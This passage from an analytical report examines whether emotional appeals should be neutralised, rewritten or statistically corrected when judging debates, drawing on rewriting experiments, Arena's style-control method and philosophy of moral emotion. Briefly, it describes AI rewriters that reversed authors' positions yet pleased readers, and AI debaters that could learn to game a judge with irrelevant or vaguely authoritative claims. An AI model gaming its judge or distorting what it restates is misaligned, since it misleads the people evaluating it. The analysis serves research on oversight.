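The careful version splits "cruel" into a description (the staff cause suffering) and a judgement (they have no good enough reason). This makes the argument easier to answer, because the judgement is now stated rather than assumed. The other advocate can reply that there is a good reason, since lying to Margaret treats her like a child. But "cruel" also suggests that the staff don't care how Margaret feels, and the careful version leaves this out. The rewriter has to guess whether the first advocate meant it, and so whether leaving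 it out drops an accusation or corrects an exaggeration.

Philosophers disagree about whether a rewriter can cleanly separate description from evaluation. Some think a thick term such as "cruel" is a description with approval or disapproval attached, so a patient rewriter could always state the facts and leave the verdict to the judge. Others think people can't tell which acts count as cruel unless they understand what is bad about cruelty, so no neutral description picks out the same acts. Even if the second group is right, the loss may be small in a single case, because the judge only has to understand what happens to Margaret, not everything that could count as cruel.

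### Testing the rewriting step

Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, tested the rewriting step but not the whole procedure. They began with 250 pairs of arguments, 150 in English and 100 in German. The arguments in each pair took the same side on the same topic, but one was meant to be more emotional. Most came from speeches in the British and German parliaments, on subjects such as refugees, war and animal welfare. The rest came from an English debate website and a curated German collection that included arguments about factual claims, such as whether sharks can get cancer.

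The researchers used the language model GPT-4o to remove emotion from the more emotional argument and add it to the plainer one. GPT-4o had to keep the same stance and a similar style and length. If an automatic classifier found that the tone had not changed as intended, GPT-4o tried again, up to five times.

Three people compared each of 50 rewrites with its original and rated how well it kept the content. The average rating was 4.5 out of 5, where 4 meant the same claims with minor differences in content and 5 meant identical content in a different style.

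Five people then judged which argument in each pair was more convincing, first in the original pair and then in versions where GPT-4o had rewritten one or both arguments. They never compared an argument with its own rewrite, because their answers might then have reflected their beliefs about whether emotion should count.

The change in emotion left the verdict the same in roughly 54% to 62% of cases, depending on the collection. When verdicts changed, the direction varied by collection. In the parliamentary speeches, emotion made an argument more convincing about 8 percentage points more often than it made it less convincing. On the debate website, the two effects were about equally common. In the curated German arguments, emotion made an argument less convincing in 30% of cases and more convincing in 14%.

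The share of unchanged verdicts is hard to interpret. An argument can lose some force and still beat a much weaker one, so an unchanged verdict doesn't prove that the rewrite had no effect. People also change their minds for no particular reason, and there is no measure of how often, because nobody in the study judged the same pair twice. All five judges agreed on only about 10% of pairs. The difference between how often rewriting helped an argument and how often it hurt is more informative, since random changes should go both ways about equally.

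The German result is also weaker evidence about neutral rewriting than it seems, because the supposedly emotional arguments in that collection were hardly emotional to begin with. On a scale where higher scores mean stronger feeling, removing emotion lowered their score only from −0.38 to −0.46, while adding emotion to the plainer arguments raised theirs from 0.08 to 0.76. One of the added passages calls sharks majestic and often misunderstood. The result probably shows mainly that people dislike sentimental explanations of biology, and a neutral rewriter wouldn't add sentiment.

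Eleven AI models, mostly from 2024, judged the same pairs and showed a similar overall pattern. But they were poor at predicting which individual human verdicts would change, so researchers can't simply use AI judges like these to find out how a rewrite will affect a human judge's verdict.

Chen and Eger's experiment suggests that neutral rewriting would change a fair number of verdicts in political debates. It doesn't show whether the new verdicts would be better, because they measured which argument people found convincing, not which was right, and didn't separate justified emotions from unjustified ones.

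### Training a model to rewrite arguments

GPT-4o needed only an instruction to rewrite arguments. Ziegenbein, Skitalinskaya and colleagues (2024) instead trained models for this task, with online forums in mind. In *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback*, they aimed to turn inappropriate arguments into appropriate ones. They counted an argument as inappropriate if, for example, it used excessive or deceptive emotion, showed no openness to discussion, or was too unclear to follow.

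They used reinforcement learning, with two programs scoring each rewrite from 0 to 1. One measured how similar it was to the original, and the other how appropriate it was. The reward combined the two scores:

reward = α × similarity + (1 − α) × appropriateness

The researchers choose α, which sets how heavily changes to the content count against a rewrite. Suppose one rewrite is faithful but still rude, scoring 0.9 for faithfulness and 0.2 for politeness, and another is polite but loose, scoring 0.4 and 0.9. If α is 0.5, the loose rewrite has the higher combined score, 0.65 to 0.55. If α is 0.7, the faithful one scores higher, 0.69 to 0.55. A further penalty kept the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

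The team trained four versions with different weights and tested them on 225 inappropriate arguments. It compared their rewrites with those from the same model before this training and from five people hired for the task. Other people rated how well each rewrite kept the original meaning and ranked the six rewrites of each argument by comparing them in pairs.

| Rewriter | Arguments made appropriate | Meaning kept (1 to 5) | Average rank (1 is best) |
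|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for appropriateness only | 96% | 2.65 | 1.89 |
| Rewarded more for appropriateness | 93% | 2.96 | 2.43 |
| Rewarded equally for both | 83% | 3.38 | 4.01 |
| Rewarded more for similarity | 37% | 4.75 | 5.15 |
| Before this training | 62% | 4.17 | 4.32 |
| People | 77% | 3.48 | 3.18 |

Among the trained versions, the more a version improved the tone, the less of the content it preserved. Readers still liked the least faithful rewriter best. According to their comments, its rewrites in rare cases reversed or neutralised the author's position, sometimes by changing a single word such as "not" or by adding points for the other side.

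An author on a forum could object to such a change, but a judge in a debate reads only the restatement. These results suggest that the judge might be quite satisfied with a restatement that misrepresents the advocate, so readers' approval can't replace a check by someone who has seen the original.

The human rewriters also faced this trade-off. They kept less of the meaning than the untrained model did, so hiring people to rewrite the arguments would not guarantee accuracy.

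Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (April 2026) tried smaller changes in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*. Their model suggests separate edits within sentences, each of which an author can accept or reject. An edit counts towards the reward only if it stays close to the original sentence, does not make the grammar worse, and adds and deletes text in a pattern that resembles human editing.

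Human raters rated these edits 4.41 out of 5 for similarity to the original, compared with 3.13 for edits by the equally weighted model from 2024. Most of the improvement came from starting with a newer model, which scored 4.29 before any training.

A single round of editing made only 42% of the arguments appropriate. Feeding the edited arguments back in, for eleven rounds in total, raised the share by 24 percentage points but lowered their similarity to the originals from about 0.74 to 0.50. Each edit stayed close to the sentence it changed, yet the meaning of the whole argument drifted. A checker should therefore compare a restatement with the advocate's original, not with the previous draft.

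Readers again preferred the more heavily edited version. They ranked the result of eleven rounds first 82% of the time, ahead of the result of one round.

### When the writer can refuse

The 2026 team recommends that authors review every edit. It worries that automatic rewriting could become "tone policing" that falls hardest on groups that argue differently from the norm in the training data.

*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which people who disagreed about American gun laws chatted online in pairs. In some pairs, the language model GPT-3 offered one partner three new versions of certain messages before they were sent. One version restated the other person's point, one acknowledged their right to a different view, and one was simply more polite. The writer could send any of these, edit them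 or keep the original.

The study had 1,574 participants, and writers accepted about two thirds of the suggestions. Partners of people who received at least one suggestion rated the conversation about 4 percentage points better and were about 2.5 points more willing to respect opponents' views. The increase in willingness to respect opponents' views was about 6 points in conversations with all four planned suggestions, though fewer than half the participants had chats that long. Almost three months later, the researchers found no remaining effect.

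GPT-3's suggestions didn't change people's views on gun laws any more than ordinary conversation did. This is mildly encouraging for neutral rewriting, since rewrites that secretly favored one side might have shifted opinions. But nobody in these chats had to judge which side had argued better. The rewrites also weren't neutral, because the accepted versions contained more positive emotion than the originals.

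Argyle and colleagues checked that the rewritten messages covered the same topics as the originals. This would catch a change of subject from school safety to background checks, but not a change of wording from "sobs until lunch" to "causes distress".

Unlike people in a friendly chat, advocates in a debate are trying to win, so they will reject any restatement that weakens a moving phrase that is helping them. A fairer rule would let them object only when a restatement changes what they claimed, and the checker would decide whether it does. Margaret's advocate could then get the factual detail "every morning" restored, but not the emotional appeal "anyone with a heart".

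### How a restatement can mislead

A rewriter can help one side even if it treats both alike. Those who want Margaret told the truth might argue that residents have a right to it and will stop trusting staff who lie. That argument is already abstract, so a rewriter would change little. The argument for sparing her the truth depends on what her mornings are like, so the same instructions could remove much of it.

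AI models may also generally favor pleasant language. *CLEAR* (2025), a study of how language models rewrite arguments, describes earlier findings that text written by these models tends to be more positive than text written by people. It warns that this could change an argument's tone and even its position. A model with this bias would do the most harm to whichever side argues that something is terrible.

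Researchers could check whether the rewriter favours one side by asking readers to rate both sides' arguments before and after rewriting. If one side's ratings regularly fell more, the rewriter might be biased. But that side might also have relied more on rhetorical tricks, so the test would work best on questions with known answers.

It is easier to demonstrate that rewriting can understate severity, because this happens in one of Chen and Eger's examples. A British MP described Russia's "barbarous assault" on Ukraine and said that a Ukrainian association in Britain had received "millions in donations". In GPT-4o's version, the assault became a "conflict" that President Putin had initiated, and the donations became "financial contributions". "Barbarous" is a thick term, so removing it is at least debatable. But "millions" is a quantity, and without it a reader can't tell whether people gave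 millions of pounds or a few hundred.

The loss matters most when a judge has to compare harms. If a rewriter turns both a slap and a month of beatings into "physical mistreatment", the judge can't see that one is far worse. A checker could list every number, duration, injury and cause in the original and reject any restatement that leaves one out. This would preserve "until lunch" and "millions", but not what "barbarous" conveys.

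Neutral language can also make a bad argument look respectable. In the dispute about the river, suppose that no doctor has said anything, but the advocate against the factory writes, "They are poisoning us, and any doctor who isn't bought will tell you so!" A rewriter might produce, "Independent medical professionals have expressed concern about contamination." The restatement removes the tone that suggested the advocate had no evidence, and it sounds like a report that somebody could look up.

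GPT-4o's instructions in the experiment could encourage this, because they asked for a rewrite of similar length. If an argument consists only of outrage, a neutral rewrite needs new content to reach that length. Chen and Eger cite earlier research that classified 6% of arguments as purely emotional. Facing a similar problem, the 2024 team that trained a rewriter sensibly concluded that deleting an irrelevant, offensive sentence may be better than rewriting it. A rewriter for debates should be free to return a blank, or to write that the advocate gives no evidence.

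Training AI debaters on a judge's verdicts on the restatements would add another difficulty. The debaters would gain nothing from emotive wording that the rewriter removed, so they would learn to write whatever still persuaded the judge after rewriting. That might be better evidence, but it might also be frightening facts of little relevance, or vague accusations that sound like expert opinion once rewritten.

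Nobody appears to have published an experiment that rewrites both sides' debate speeches in neutral language before a judge decides. The detective debates by Liu and colleagues would be a good place to start, because the culprits are known and the manipulated speeches already exist. Researchers could rewrite both sides' speeches and see whether the 8.6-point advantage shrinks and whether people name the culprit more often. To test for flattening, they could restate pairs of wrongs that nearly everyone ranks the same way and see whether readers still rank them that way.

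### Removing only the formatting

The risks are much smaller when a program changes only the layout, because it can delete bold type, headings and bullet points without altering the words. Removing this formatting matters most for AI judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared how people and five AI judges responded to answers with and without it. People preferred the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the five AI judges preferred it between 73% and 97% of the time. The study recommends either making the formatting uniform before judging or telling the judge to ignore it.

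Instructing the judge to ignore style takes less work than rewriting the arguments, and it leaves their content unchanged. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) instructed its AI judges to disregard presentation, quote each side's exact words on every disputed point, and consider each argument in its strongest form. Requiring exact quotations guards against a judge inventing a weaker argument and rejecting that instead. But in the DeepMind experiments, an instruction to ignore persuasive language did not protect the judge from its influence.

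### Correcting the votes afterwards

Another approach is to let judges read everything and then subtract the estimated effect of style from their votes. The website Arena, formerly LMArena, does this when it ranks AI models. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method for ranking competitors from the results of their contests.

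The method gives each model a strength. If models A and B have strengths a and b, the chance that A wins depends only on the difference between them. Style control adds terms for how the two answers differ in style:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = a − b + γ₁L + γ₂F + γ₃T

L, F and T are the differences in length, formatting and tone, though in practice formatting and tone each need several terms. Each γ measures how strongly that difference affects votes. The computer estimates the γs and the models' strengths together from all the votes. The ranking uses only the strengths, which estimate how the models would do if their styles were the same.

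For length, L starts as the difference between the two answers' token counts (tokens are words or parts of words) divided by their sum. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens give a value of 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens give 0.33, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. The site then rescales these values to make different features comparable.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, the post that introduced the method, reports a much larger effect for length (0.249) than for lists (0.031), headings (0.024) or bold type (0.019).

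Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes, so s is 0.405. A's answers score one unit higher than B's on the rescaled measures of both length and lists, and are more cheerful. The effect of cheerfulness below is invented, and the other effects come from the post.

| Part of the calculation | Value |
|---|---|
| A's observed advantage (60% of votes) | 0.405 |
| Longer answers | −0.249 |
| More lists | −0.031 |
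| More cheerful tone (invented) | −0.100 |
| Difference in strength that remains | 0.025 |

A difference of 0.025 corresponds to winning about 51% of votes. Nearly all of A's lead disappears, and the two models are about equal.

When LMSYS controlled for length and formatting among models from 2024, the top model stayed first in the overall ranking, but other models moved. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th.

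In a later analysis, Arena added the number of emojis and the tone of each answer, which another AI model rated on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Neutral answers also lost to answers of every other tone except mildly negative ones. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them.

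Rewriting only the side that seems more emotional might give the other side an advantage, simply because its argument would then sound livelier. The evidence for this risk is indirect, since the penalty for neutral language was found in chatbot answers rather than debate speeches.

After the correction for tone and emojis, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site said Meta should have made it clearer that this version of Llama was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". This kind of correction reduces the benefit of such customisation, but only for features that someone has thought to measure.

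The list of features keeps growing. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the site found two new biases in votes from a different kind of session and added a term for each. Users had favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that also controls for how long an answer takes to load.

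### What the correction can't separate

Loading time has nothing to do with whether an answer is true, so subtracting its effect is fairly safe. Subtracting the effect of length is riskier, because a model that explains each step of a calculation may write longer answers and also get more of them right. Nobody assigned the lengths in Arena's data at random, so the adjustment may remove some of that extra quality as if it were an effect of length. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and proposes randomised trials.

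Correcting for emotional language poses the same problem in a moral debate. If advocates write more movingly about worse wrongs, the correction would also remove some of the votes they earned because the wrong was worse.

A correction for one task also doesn't transfer easily to another. In August 2025, Arena returned to the ordinary formula for its ranking of search tools because style affected votes differently there. Moral debates would need their own estimates, and perhaps separate ones for different kinds of judge. If pity attracts half the judges and repels the other half, its average effect is zero, so the formula would not correct for it.

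The correction would also require many votes. If 60 of 100 judges chose one side and the correction brought that down to 51, the debate would be too close to call. With a single judge, the correction could only make the verdict less certain, because it can't show what that judge would have decided without the moving language.

Neutral rewriting could supply the missing randomised trials. Researchers would randomly assign judges to read either the original speech or a neutral restatement, and measure how much the wording changed their votes. Judges in later debates could then read the originals, and the researchers would subtract the measured effect from the results. But the estimate would be wrong if the restatements left out facts. If "sobs until lunch" became "causes distress", for example, the restatement would omit how long the distress lasts, and the correction would remove the effect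 of that fact along with the effect of the wording.

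## The objection that moral emotions are evidence

It makes sense to subtract the effect of "sobs until lunch" only if the judge's distress about Margaret's mornings is a distortion. Many philosophers would call it something closer to an observation. On their view, a judge who reads about a woman learning every day that her husband is dead, and feels nothing, has missed part of the case. Their objection to the rules in this report runs as follows:

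1. Some emotions respond to moral features of a situation, as pity responds to undeserved suffering and indignation to injustice.
2. A judge who doesn't feel these emotions can overlook those features or underestimate them.
3. Rules against emotional appeals leave judges without these emotions.
4. Such rules therefore remove evidence about right and wrong, and can make moral judgements worse.

The argument can hold even if some emotions are inaccurate. Philosophers call an emotion fitting when it represents its object correctly. Fear is fitting when the thing feared is dangerous, so fear of a harmless spider is real but not fitting.

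The third premise is the easiest to overlook and probably the weakest. The careful restatement of Margaret's case left out the insult but mentioned the crying, and it was still sad to read. A restriction removes a fitting emotion only if it also removes the facts that justify the emotion, or if the judge can't respond to those facts when stated flatly.

### Emotions as judgements and as perceptions

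Dan Kahan and Martha Nussbaum made an influential legal case for taking emotions seriously in *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Criminal Law* (1996). Kahan restates their distinction between mechanistic and evaluative conceptions in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Perplexed–once more–by “emotions in criminal law,” Part 2*. In the mechanistic conception, an emotion is a thoughtless surge that excuses a crime to the extent that it takes away self-control. In the evaluative conception, an emotion is an appraisal of what matters, which other people can assess as reasonable or unreasonable.

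The two conceptions lead to different judgments when someone kills in a rage. Suppose one man kills a stranger he has just caught abusing his daughter, and another kills a stranger who took his parking space. If both lost control completely, the mechanistic conception excuses them equally. Most people would be more lenient towards the father because his rage reflected a sound view of how badly the stranger had wronged his child, which means they are assessing the emotion itself as well as its force.

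The same choice applies to jurors. A court should try to keep them calm if their anger is only a surge of feeling. But if their anger is an appraisal, the court has to ask whether it is correct, and a rule against all anger would exclude sound appraisals along with bad ones.

Tappolet (2016), in *Emotion and Perception*, likens emotions to perceptions rather than judgements. In her example, a huge dog leaps towards a walker, whose fear represents the dog as dangerous, much as sight represents it as large. Like sight, fear has a characteristic feel and isn't under direct control. It also doesn't require thinking in terms of danger, since a loud noise is enough to frighten someone.

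If she is right, a judge who lacks the relevant emotions is like a colour-blind person who can learn from others that ripe tomatoes are red but would struggle to sort a basket of them alone. This comparison is the best support for the second premise.

Comparing emotion to sight is awkward because people call phobias irrational, but nobody calls a person irrational for seeing an optical illusion. Tappolet answers that emotional systems are plastic, so it makes sense to criticise a fear that a person could learn to lose. That seems reasonable, but it weakens the case for trusting any particular judge's feelings. If experience shapes emotional responses, two judges with different upbringings may perceive different wrongs in the same facts.

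### Giving reasons for anger

An advocate can arouse anger by shouting or by describing something that deserves it. Brinton (1988), in *Appeal to the Angry Emotions*, argues that the second is a form of argument, which can be good or bad like any other. His two tests are whether the facts the speaker gives would, if true, justify the feeling, and whether the intensity of the feeling is appropriate to those facts. Whether the facts are true is a separate question, as with any argument.

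Brinton applies these tests to a speech that Frederick Douglass gave in England in 1846, after he had escaped from slavery in America. Douglass wanted slaveholders to face condemnation on every side until shame forced them to release the people they held. Most of the speech describes what slaveholders did. Douglass documented some of his claims, and his audience could have checked others. If the claims were true, indignation was the right response, and Douglass thought no decent person could avoid feeling it.

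A neutral rewriter could have badly damaged Douglass's speech by replacing his descriptions with the accepted vocabulary of the time. Slaveholders used mild words, such as "correction" for whipping, so the rewriter would have adopted his opponents' description of the facts.

Brinton's other example is harder to assess. In 427 BC, after the city of Mytilene had revolted against Athens, the Athenian assembly debated whether to kill all the city's adult men or only the captured rebels. Cleon argued for killing all the men. He said the Mytileneans had walls, warships, their own government and generous treatment from Athens, so their revolt was calculated aggression. Brinton thinks an Athenian might reasonably have seen this as grounds for anger. He leaves open whether those grounds justified as much anger as Cleon wanted, and whether a massacre was an appropriate response.

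In Thucydides' account of the debate, Cleon's opponent Diodotus pointed out that the common people of Mytilene had taken no part in the revolt and had handed over the city as soon as they had weapons. Anger at the leaders may have been fitting, but Cleon was directing it at thousands of men who had done Athens no wrong.

The assembly narrowly sided with Diodotus, so a reply based on facts defeated the appeal to anger without any ban. But the Athenians had voted for the massacre the day before, and a ship carrying the order had already sailed. A second ship reached Mytilene just in time to stop the killing.

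### Whether a feeling adds anything to the facts

A judge who has all the facts may not need the feeling as well. The philosopher Michael Brady defends a view of this kind in his 2013 book *Emotional Insight*, which Monteleone reviews under the same title. According to Brady, an emotion captures and holds a person's attention, which prompts a search for reasons. Someone afraid of a lion looks more closely and notices the claws and teeth that make it dangerous. The fear is only a stand-in for these reasons until the person finds them, and after that it adds nothing to the case for believing that the lion is dangerous.

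If Brady is right, a restriction on emotional appeals removes no evidence as long as it allows every relevant fact. A judge who knows that Margaret hears the news as if for the first time every morning and cries until lunch already has the grounds for pity, so treating the pity as a further reason would count her suffering twice.

On Brady's view, emotions can still prompt a judge to look for reasons, and a restriction could disrupt this. A judge who pities Margaret may wonder whether she remembers anything of the conversation by the afternoon, or whether she would ask less often if her husband's photograph were in her room. An unmoved judge might never think of these questions. Adversarial argument makes up for some of this loss because the opposing advocates have their own motives to look for reasons.

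Emotions can also misdirect the search. Monteleone gives the example of a dangerous driver who becomes angry when another driver honks at him. His anger helps him find reasons to blame somebody else, perhaps ingenious ones, rather than find out who was at fault. Mock jurors in Bright and Goodman-Delahunty's experiment may have done something similar when they became angrier after seeing photographs and then gave more weight to the prosecution's evidence.

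Defenders of the perceptual view have replied to the claim that emotions are only stand-ins. Vahid (2025), in *The perceptual model*, argues that this claim confuses the reasons that exist with the reasons a person possesses. The lion's claws are a reason to think it dangerous even if nobody has noticed them. A frightened person who hasn't noticed them may still possess a reason, through the fear itself. *The Epistemology of Emotional Experience* defends the related claim that emotional experiences can be reasons for beliefs about value. It answers, among others, the argument that emotions seem to differ from sense perceptions because people can always ask why someone ought to feel an emotion.

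This dispute matters less to someone reading a debate than to someone facing a lion, because the reader has time to look for the reasons and can ask the advocates for them. A feeling is still useful when a judge responds to a pattern that nobody has managed to describe. A list of neutral facts may leave out something that a person who understands the word "cruel" would notice.

Even if a judge's feelings are good evidence, advocates may make them less reliable by arousing them. Suppose half the acts a judge hears about are wrong and half are harmless, and he condemns exactly the ones that make him angry.

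| How the judge hears each case | Wrongs that anger him | Harmless acts that anger him | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full account in plain words | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Skilled appeal to anger | 90% | 70% | 60% |
| Account stripped of detail | 30% | 10% | 60% |

The skilled advocate gets the judge to notice a few more wrongs but also makes him angry about most harmless acts, so his anger is no longer a good guide to whether an act was wrong. Removing the detail does as much damage, because he then fails to get angry at most wrongs. Someone who values moral emotions as evidence has a reason to restrict some appeals to them. Aristotle gave much the same reason when he compared stirring up a juror's emotions to warping a ruler before using it. Nobody has measured what shares of wrongs and harmless acts actually anger judges under these conditions.

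### When a fitting emotion is wrong to feel

Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson warn against deciding whether an emotion fits by asking whether it is morally good to feel it. Someone who infers that an emotion doesn't fit because it would be wrong to feel it commits what they call the moralistic fallacy. Envy can fit when a rival has something good that you lack, even if a better person would not feel it. A joke at a funeral may be funny although it would be wrong to laugh. Conversely, a hostage might have every reason to admire a captor who isn't admirable.

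Advocates often invite a similar mistake. An advocate who says "Anyone with a heart would say he is at work" is telling the judge that it would be shameful not to pity Margaret, which is no evidence about what the staff should do. Jurors might make the opposite mistake about a murderer, concluding that nothing in his childhood was pitiable because they think pitying him would insult his victims.

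Some philosophers think that D'Arms and Jacobson separate the two standards too sharply, since moral considerations may sometimes affect whether an emotion fits. A demeaning joke might be less funny because it is demeaning. But even an imprecise distinction reveals a gap in the objection, because an emotion can be accurate and still be evidence about something other than right and wrong. D'Arms counts the funny, the shameful, the enviable and the disgusting as real values that sometimes compete with moral value. For example, a blocked sewer is disgusting, but nobody does wrong by unblocking it.

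Disgust is the most disputed case. In 1997, the bioethicist Leon Kass argued that people's repugnance at human cloning might express a wisdom they could not fully put into words. He conceded that revulsion is not an argument, and that people now calmly accept some things that once revolted them. Nussbaum, in *Hiding from Humanity*, argues that disgust should never be a reason to criminalise an act, and should neither aggravate nor mitigate an offence. She thinks that disgust involves "magical ideas of contamination" and a wish to escape being human, whereas a reason for punishing someone should concern the harm they did.

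Kahan, Nussbaum's co-author in 1996, disagreed with her about disgust a few years later. He thought that people need it to recognise and condemn certain kinds of cruelty, and that its critics would do better to redirect it than to abandon it. Both accepted that emotions are appraisals, and so can be right or wrong, but their disagreement shows that this theory doesn't settle which emotions a court should trust.

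Nussbaum's argument is the stronger one when applied to advocates. If an act is disgusting because it is cruel, an advocate can describe the cruelty and appeal to indignation, and so loses little under a ban on appeals to disgust. If nobody can identify anything wrong with the act except that it disgusts people, there is little reason to trust their disgust, since many people once felt the same way about marriages between black and white people. But the ban would be hard to enforce, because an accurate description of torture will disgust most people, and a court can't prevent that without excluding the description.

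### One hungry girl and eleven million hungry people

The objection assumes that a judge who feels less may notice less of what matters morally. Researchers can examine this in experiments on charitable giving by changing how much people feel about a need and observing what they do. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, paid 121 people on a university campus $5 each for an unrelated survey, then invited them to donate some of it to Save the Children. Some read about Rokia, a desperately poor seven-year-old girl in Mali, and saw her photograph. Others read statistics, for example that more than 11 million people in Ethiopia needed food immediately.

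People who read about Rokia gave an average of $2.83, and those who read the statistics gave $1.17. The researchers also taught half the participants that people react more strongly to specific victims than to numbers. Participants who received this lesson gave an average of $1.36 to Rokia and $1.26 to the statistical victims. The lesson made giving more consistent by reducing gifts to the girl, without appreciably increasing gifts to the millions.

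Two further experiments found the same asymmetry. In one, people gave $2.38 when they read about Rokia alone, but $1.43 when they read about her together with the statistics. In the other, participants first answered questions that encouraged them either to calculate or to consult their feelings. Those encouraged to calculate gave Rokia $1.19, while those encouraged to consult their feelings gave her $2.34. Gifts to the statistical victims were around $1.50 in both groups.

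Small and colleagues see the bias only as inconsistency in how people value lives. They do not say that the photograph led people to give too much, because there is no correct amount to give. The participants who gave $1.17 for millions of hungry people might have been the ones making the mistake.

Which error is worse depends on the decision. If someone is deciding whether to help at all, feeling something for Rokia may bring them closer to an adequate response than reading a number does. But if a government is dividing a budget between her village and a whole region, the same feeling could lead it to misallocate the money. A rule that removed Rokia's photograph would therefore improve the budget decision but might make the decision about whether to help worse.

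Careful thought doesn't always make people colder, either. Small and colleagues describe a study in which people decided which patients with AIDS deserved subsidised treatment. When liberals were mentally distracted, they gave less help to patients they blamed for their own infection, but when they had time to think, they helped blameworthy and blameless patients equally.

The experiments with Rokia now look less reliable. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, records one attempt to repeat them, in which Maier and colleagues (2024) found no effect of identifying the victim. A 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley had already estimated the average effect as a correlation of only 0.05. When Maier and colleagues adjusted those results for journals' tendency to publish positive findings, the estimate fell to 0.002. *The elusive power of the individual victim*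 also found no difference between appeals featuring one victim and those featuring many.

The effect may still exist under some conditions. Sabato and Kogut (2021) found in *Happy to help—if it's not too sad* that people in a bad mood gave more to identified victims, but people in a good mood did not.

*Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* reports experiments in which identifying a victim made people more emotional but generally no more willing to donate. In one experiment, people who read a letter from the parents of a child with cancer felt more emotion than people who read about a hospital's work, yet were less willing to give. These findings weaken both the claim that vivid pity distorts decisions and the claim that decisions suffer without it. They are less relevant to anger, which changed more verdicts than sadness did in the experiment by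 Nuñez and colleagues on victim impact statements.

### What people count as a justified appeal

Brinton's tests require someone to decide whether an emotion fits the facts and is in proportion to them. Chen and Eger (2026), in *Justification of Emotional Appeal in Computational Argumentation*, studied how ordinary readers make these decisions. In their 2025 rewriting experiment, they had asked only which arguments people found convincing.

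They assembled 1,176 pairs, each consisting of a short emotional argument and a passage of context. The material came from British parliamentary debates on war and migration, and from claims about everyday controversies collected from Wikipedia. AI models wrote emotional versions of some arguments and altered some of the contexts, for example by replacing a United Nations report with an anonymous tweet. The altered contexts let the researchers compare how people rated the same argument when the evidence was stronger or weaker.

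Five people rated each pair, and the researchers kept the ratings of the three who agreed best with the others. The raters scored how far the context supported the argument logically, whether the type of emotion fitted the situation, whether its strength was in proportion to the evidence, and whether the appeal was acceptable by social and cultural norms. They also scored how justified the appeal was overall. Removing pairs with no clear emotional appeal left 1,028 to analyse.

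They then used a regression to estimate how closely the overall score followed each criterion when the other three stayed the same.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Socially and culturally acceptable | 0.40 |
| Strength in proportion to the evidence | 0.30 |
| Type of emotion fits the situation | 0.17 |
| Logical support from the context | 0.10 |

The low weight for logic doesn't mean that readers ignored it. Most of the contexts supported their arguments, so logical support varied too little to explain much. The four criteria also tended to rise and fall together, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Still, readers gave feelings some credit even when the context was neutral or opposed the argument, with average scores for the appeal between 2.4 and 2.7 out of 5.

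For anger, acceptability mattered most by a wide margin, with a weight of 0.60. For guilt, proportion had a weight of 0.50 and acceptability had almost none. That seems sensible, because people want to know whether they did something before they accept blame for it.

Readers didn't mark arguments down just for making a stronger emotional appeal. The researchers found 893 pairs of arguments that shared a context but differed in how emotional they were. The more emotional argument received a lower score in only 20.7% of the pairs. The remaining pairs include ties, so this doesn't show that readers usually preferred the more emotional argument. But the result doesn't support a rule that excludes appeals simply for being intense.

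All these scores measure perceived justification. The raters took each context as given. Nobody checked whether the contexts were true, and some of the altered ones were not meant to be. If people tend to think that whatever moves them is justified, the scores will contain that error and can't be used to detect it. The heavy weight on acceptability is especially worrying given D'Arms and Jacobson's warning, because an appeal can violate local norms and still fit the facts. A white audience in South Carolina in 1846 would probably have rated Douglass's speech very low on acceptability.

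### A narrower rule

These arguments count against a general ban on emotional appeals, but they don't support admitting every appeal. A narrower rule would allow an appeal under three conditions:

- The advocate states the facts behind the feeling, and someone checks them.
- The strength of the appeal matches those facts.
- The other side can answer in kind.

The requirement to state the facts follows from Brinton and Brady, who agree that the reasons for a feeling justify it. The requirement that the feeling's strength match the facts is Brinton's test of intensity. The right of reply responds to Bandes's worry about victim impact statements, that feeling for one side can stop a judge from listening to the other. Social acceptability is deliberately left off the list.

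In the dispute about the river, the photograph of the sick child fails straight away because nobody has stated a fact connecting the child to the water. Margaret's advocate may keep "she sobs until lunch" if the staff confirm it. The rule would have let Douglass speak in full, but it would have stopped Cleon from directing anger at all of Mytilene, since the facts supported anger only at some of its citizens.

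The three conditions aren't enough. A photograph of a murder victim's body can be accurate, no more horrifying than the death itself, and answerable with pictures from the defence, yet give the jurors no evidence of who the killer was. The rule therefore needs to require that the facts prompting the feeling be relevant to the point in dispute. This also excludes an appeal to disgust when the disgusting thing has nothing to do with whether anyone did wrong.

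Checking the facts has a drawback too, because someone who was alone with an abuser may have no witness or document. A rule that admitted only confirmed facts would silence the person who knows best what happened. It would be better to let her speak, and to tell the judge which of her claims are unconfirmed, so that the judge can decide how far to trust her.

It is hard to say what it means for an appeal to match the facts. Brinton later suggested that perfectly appropriate embellishment would let the audience experience a situation as if they had been there (quoted in *Shaming into Argumentation*, 2006). This standard would permit a vivid description of Margaret's mornings but not sad music under a recording of it, since nobody in the care home hears any music.

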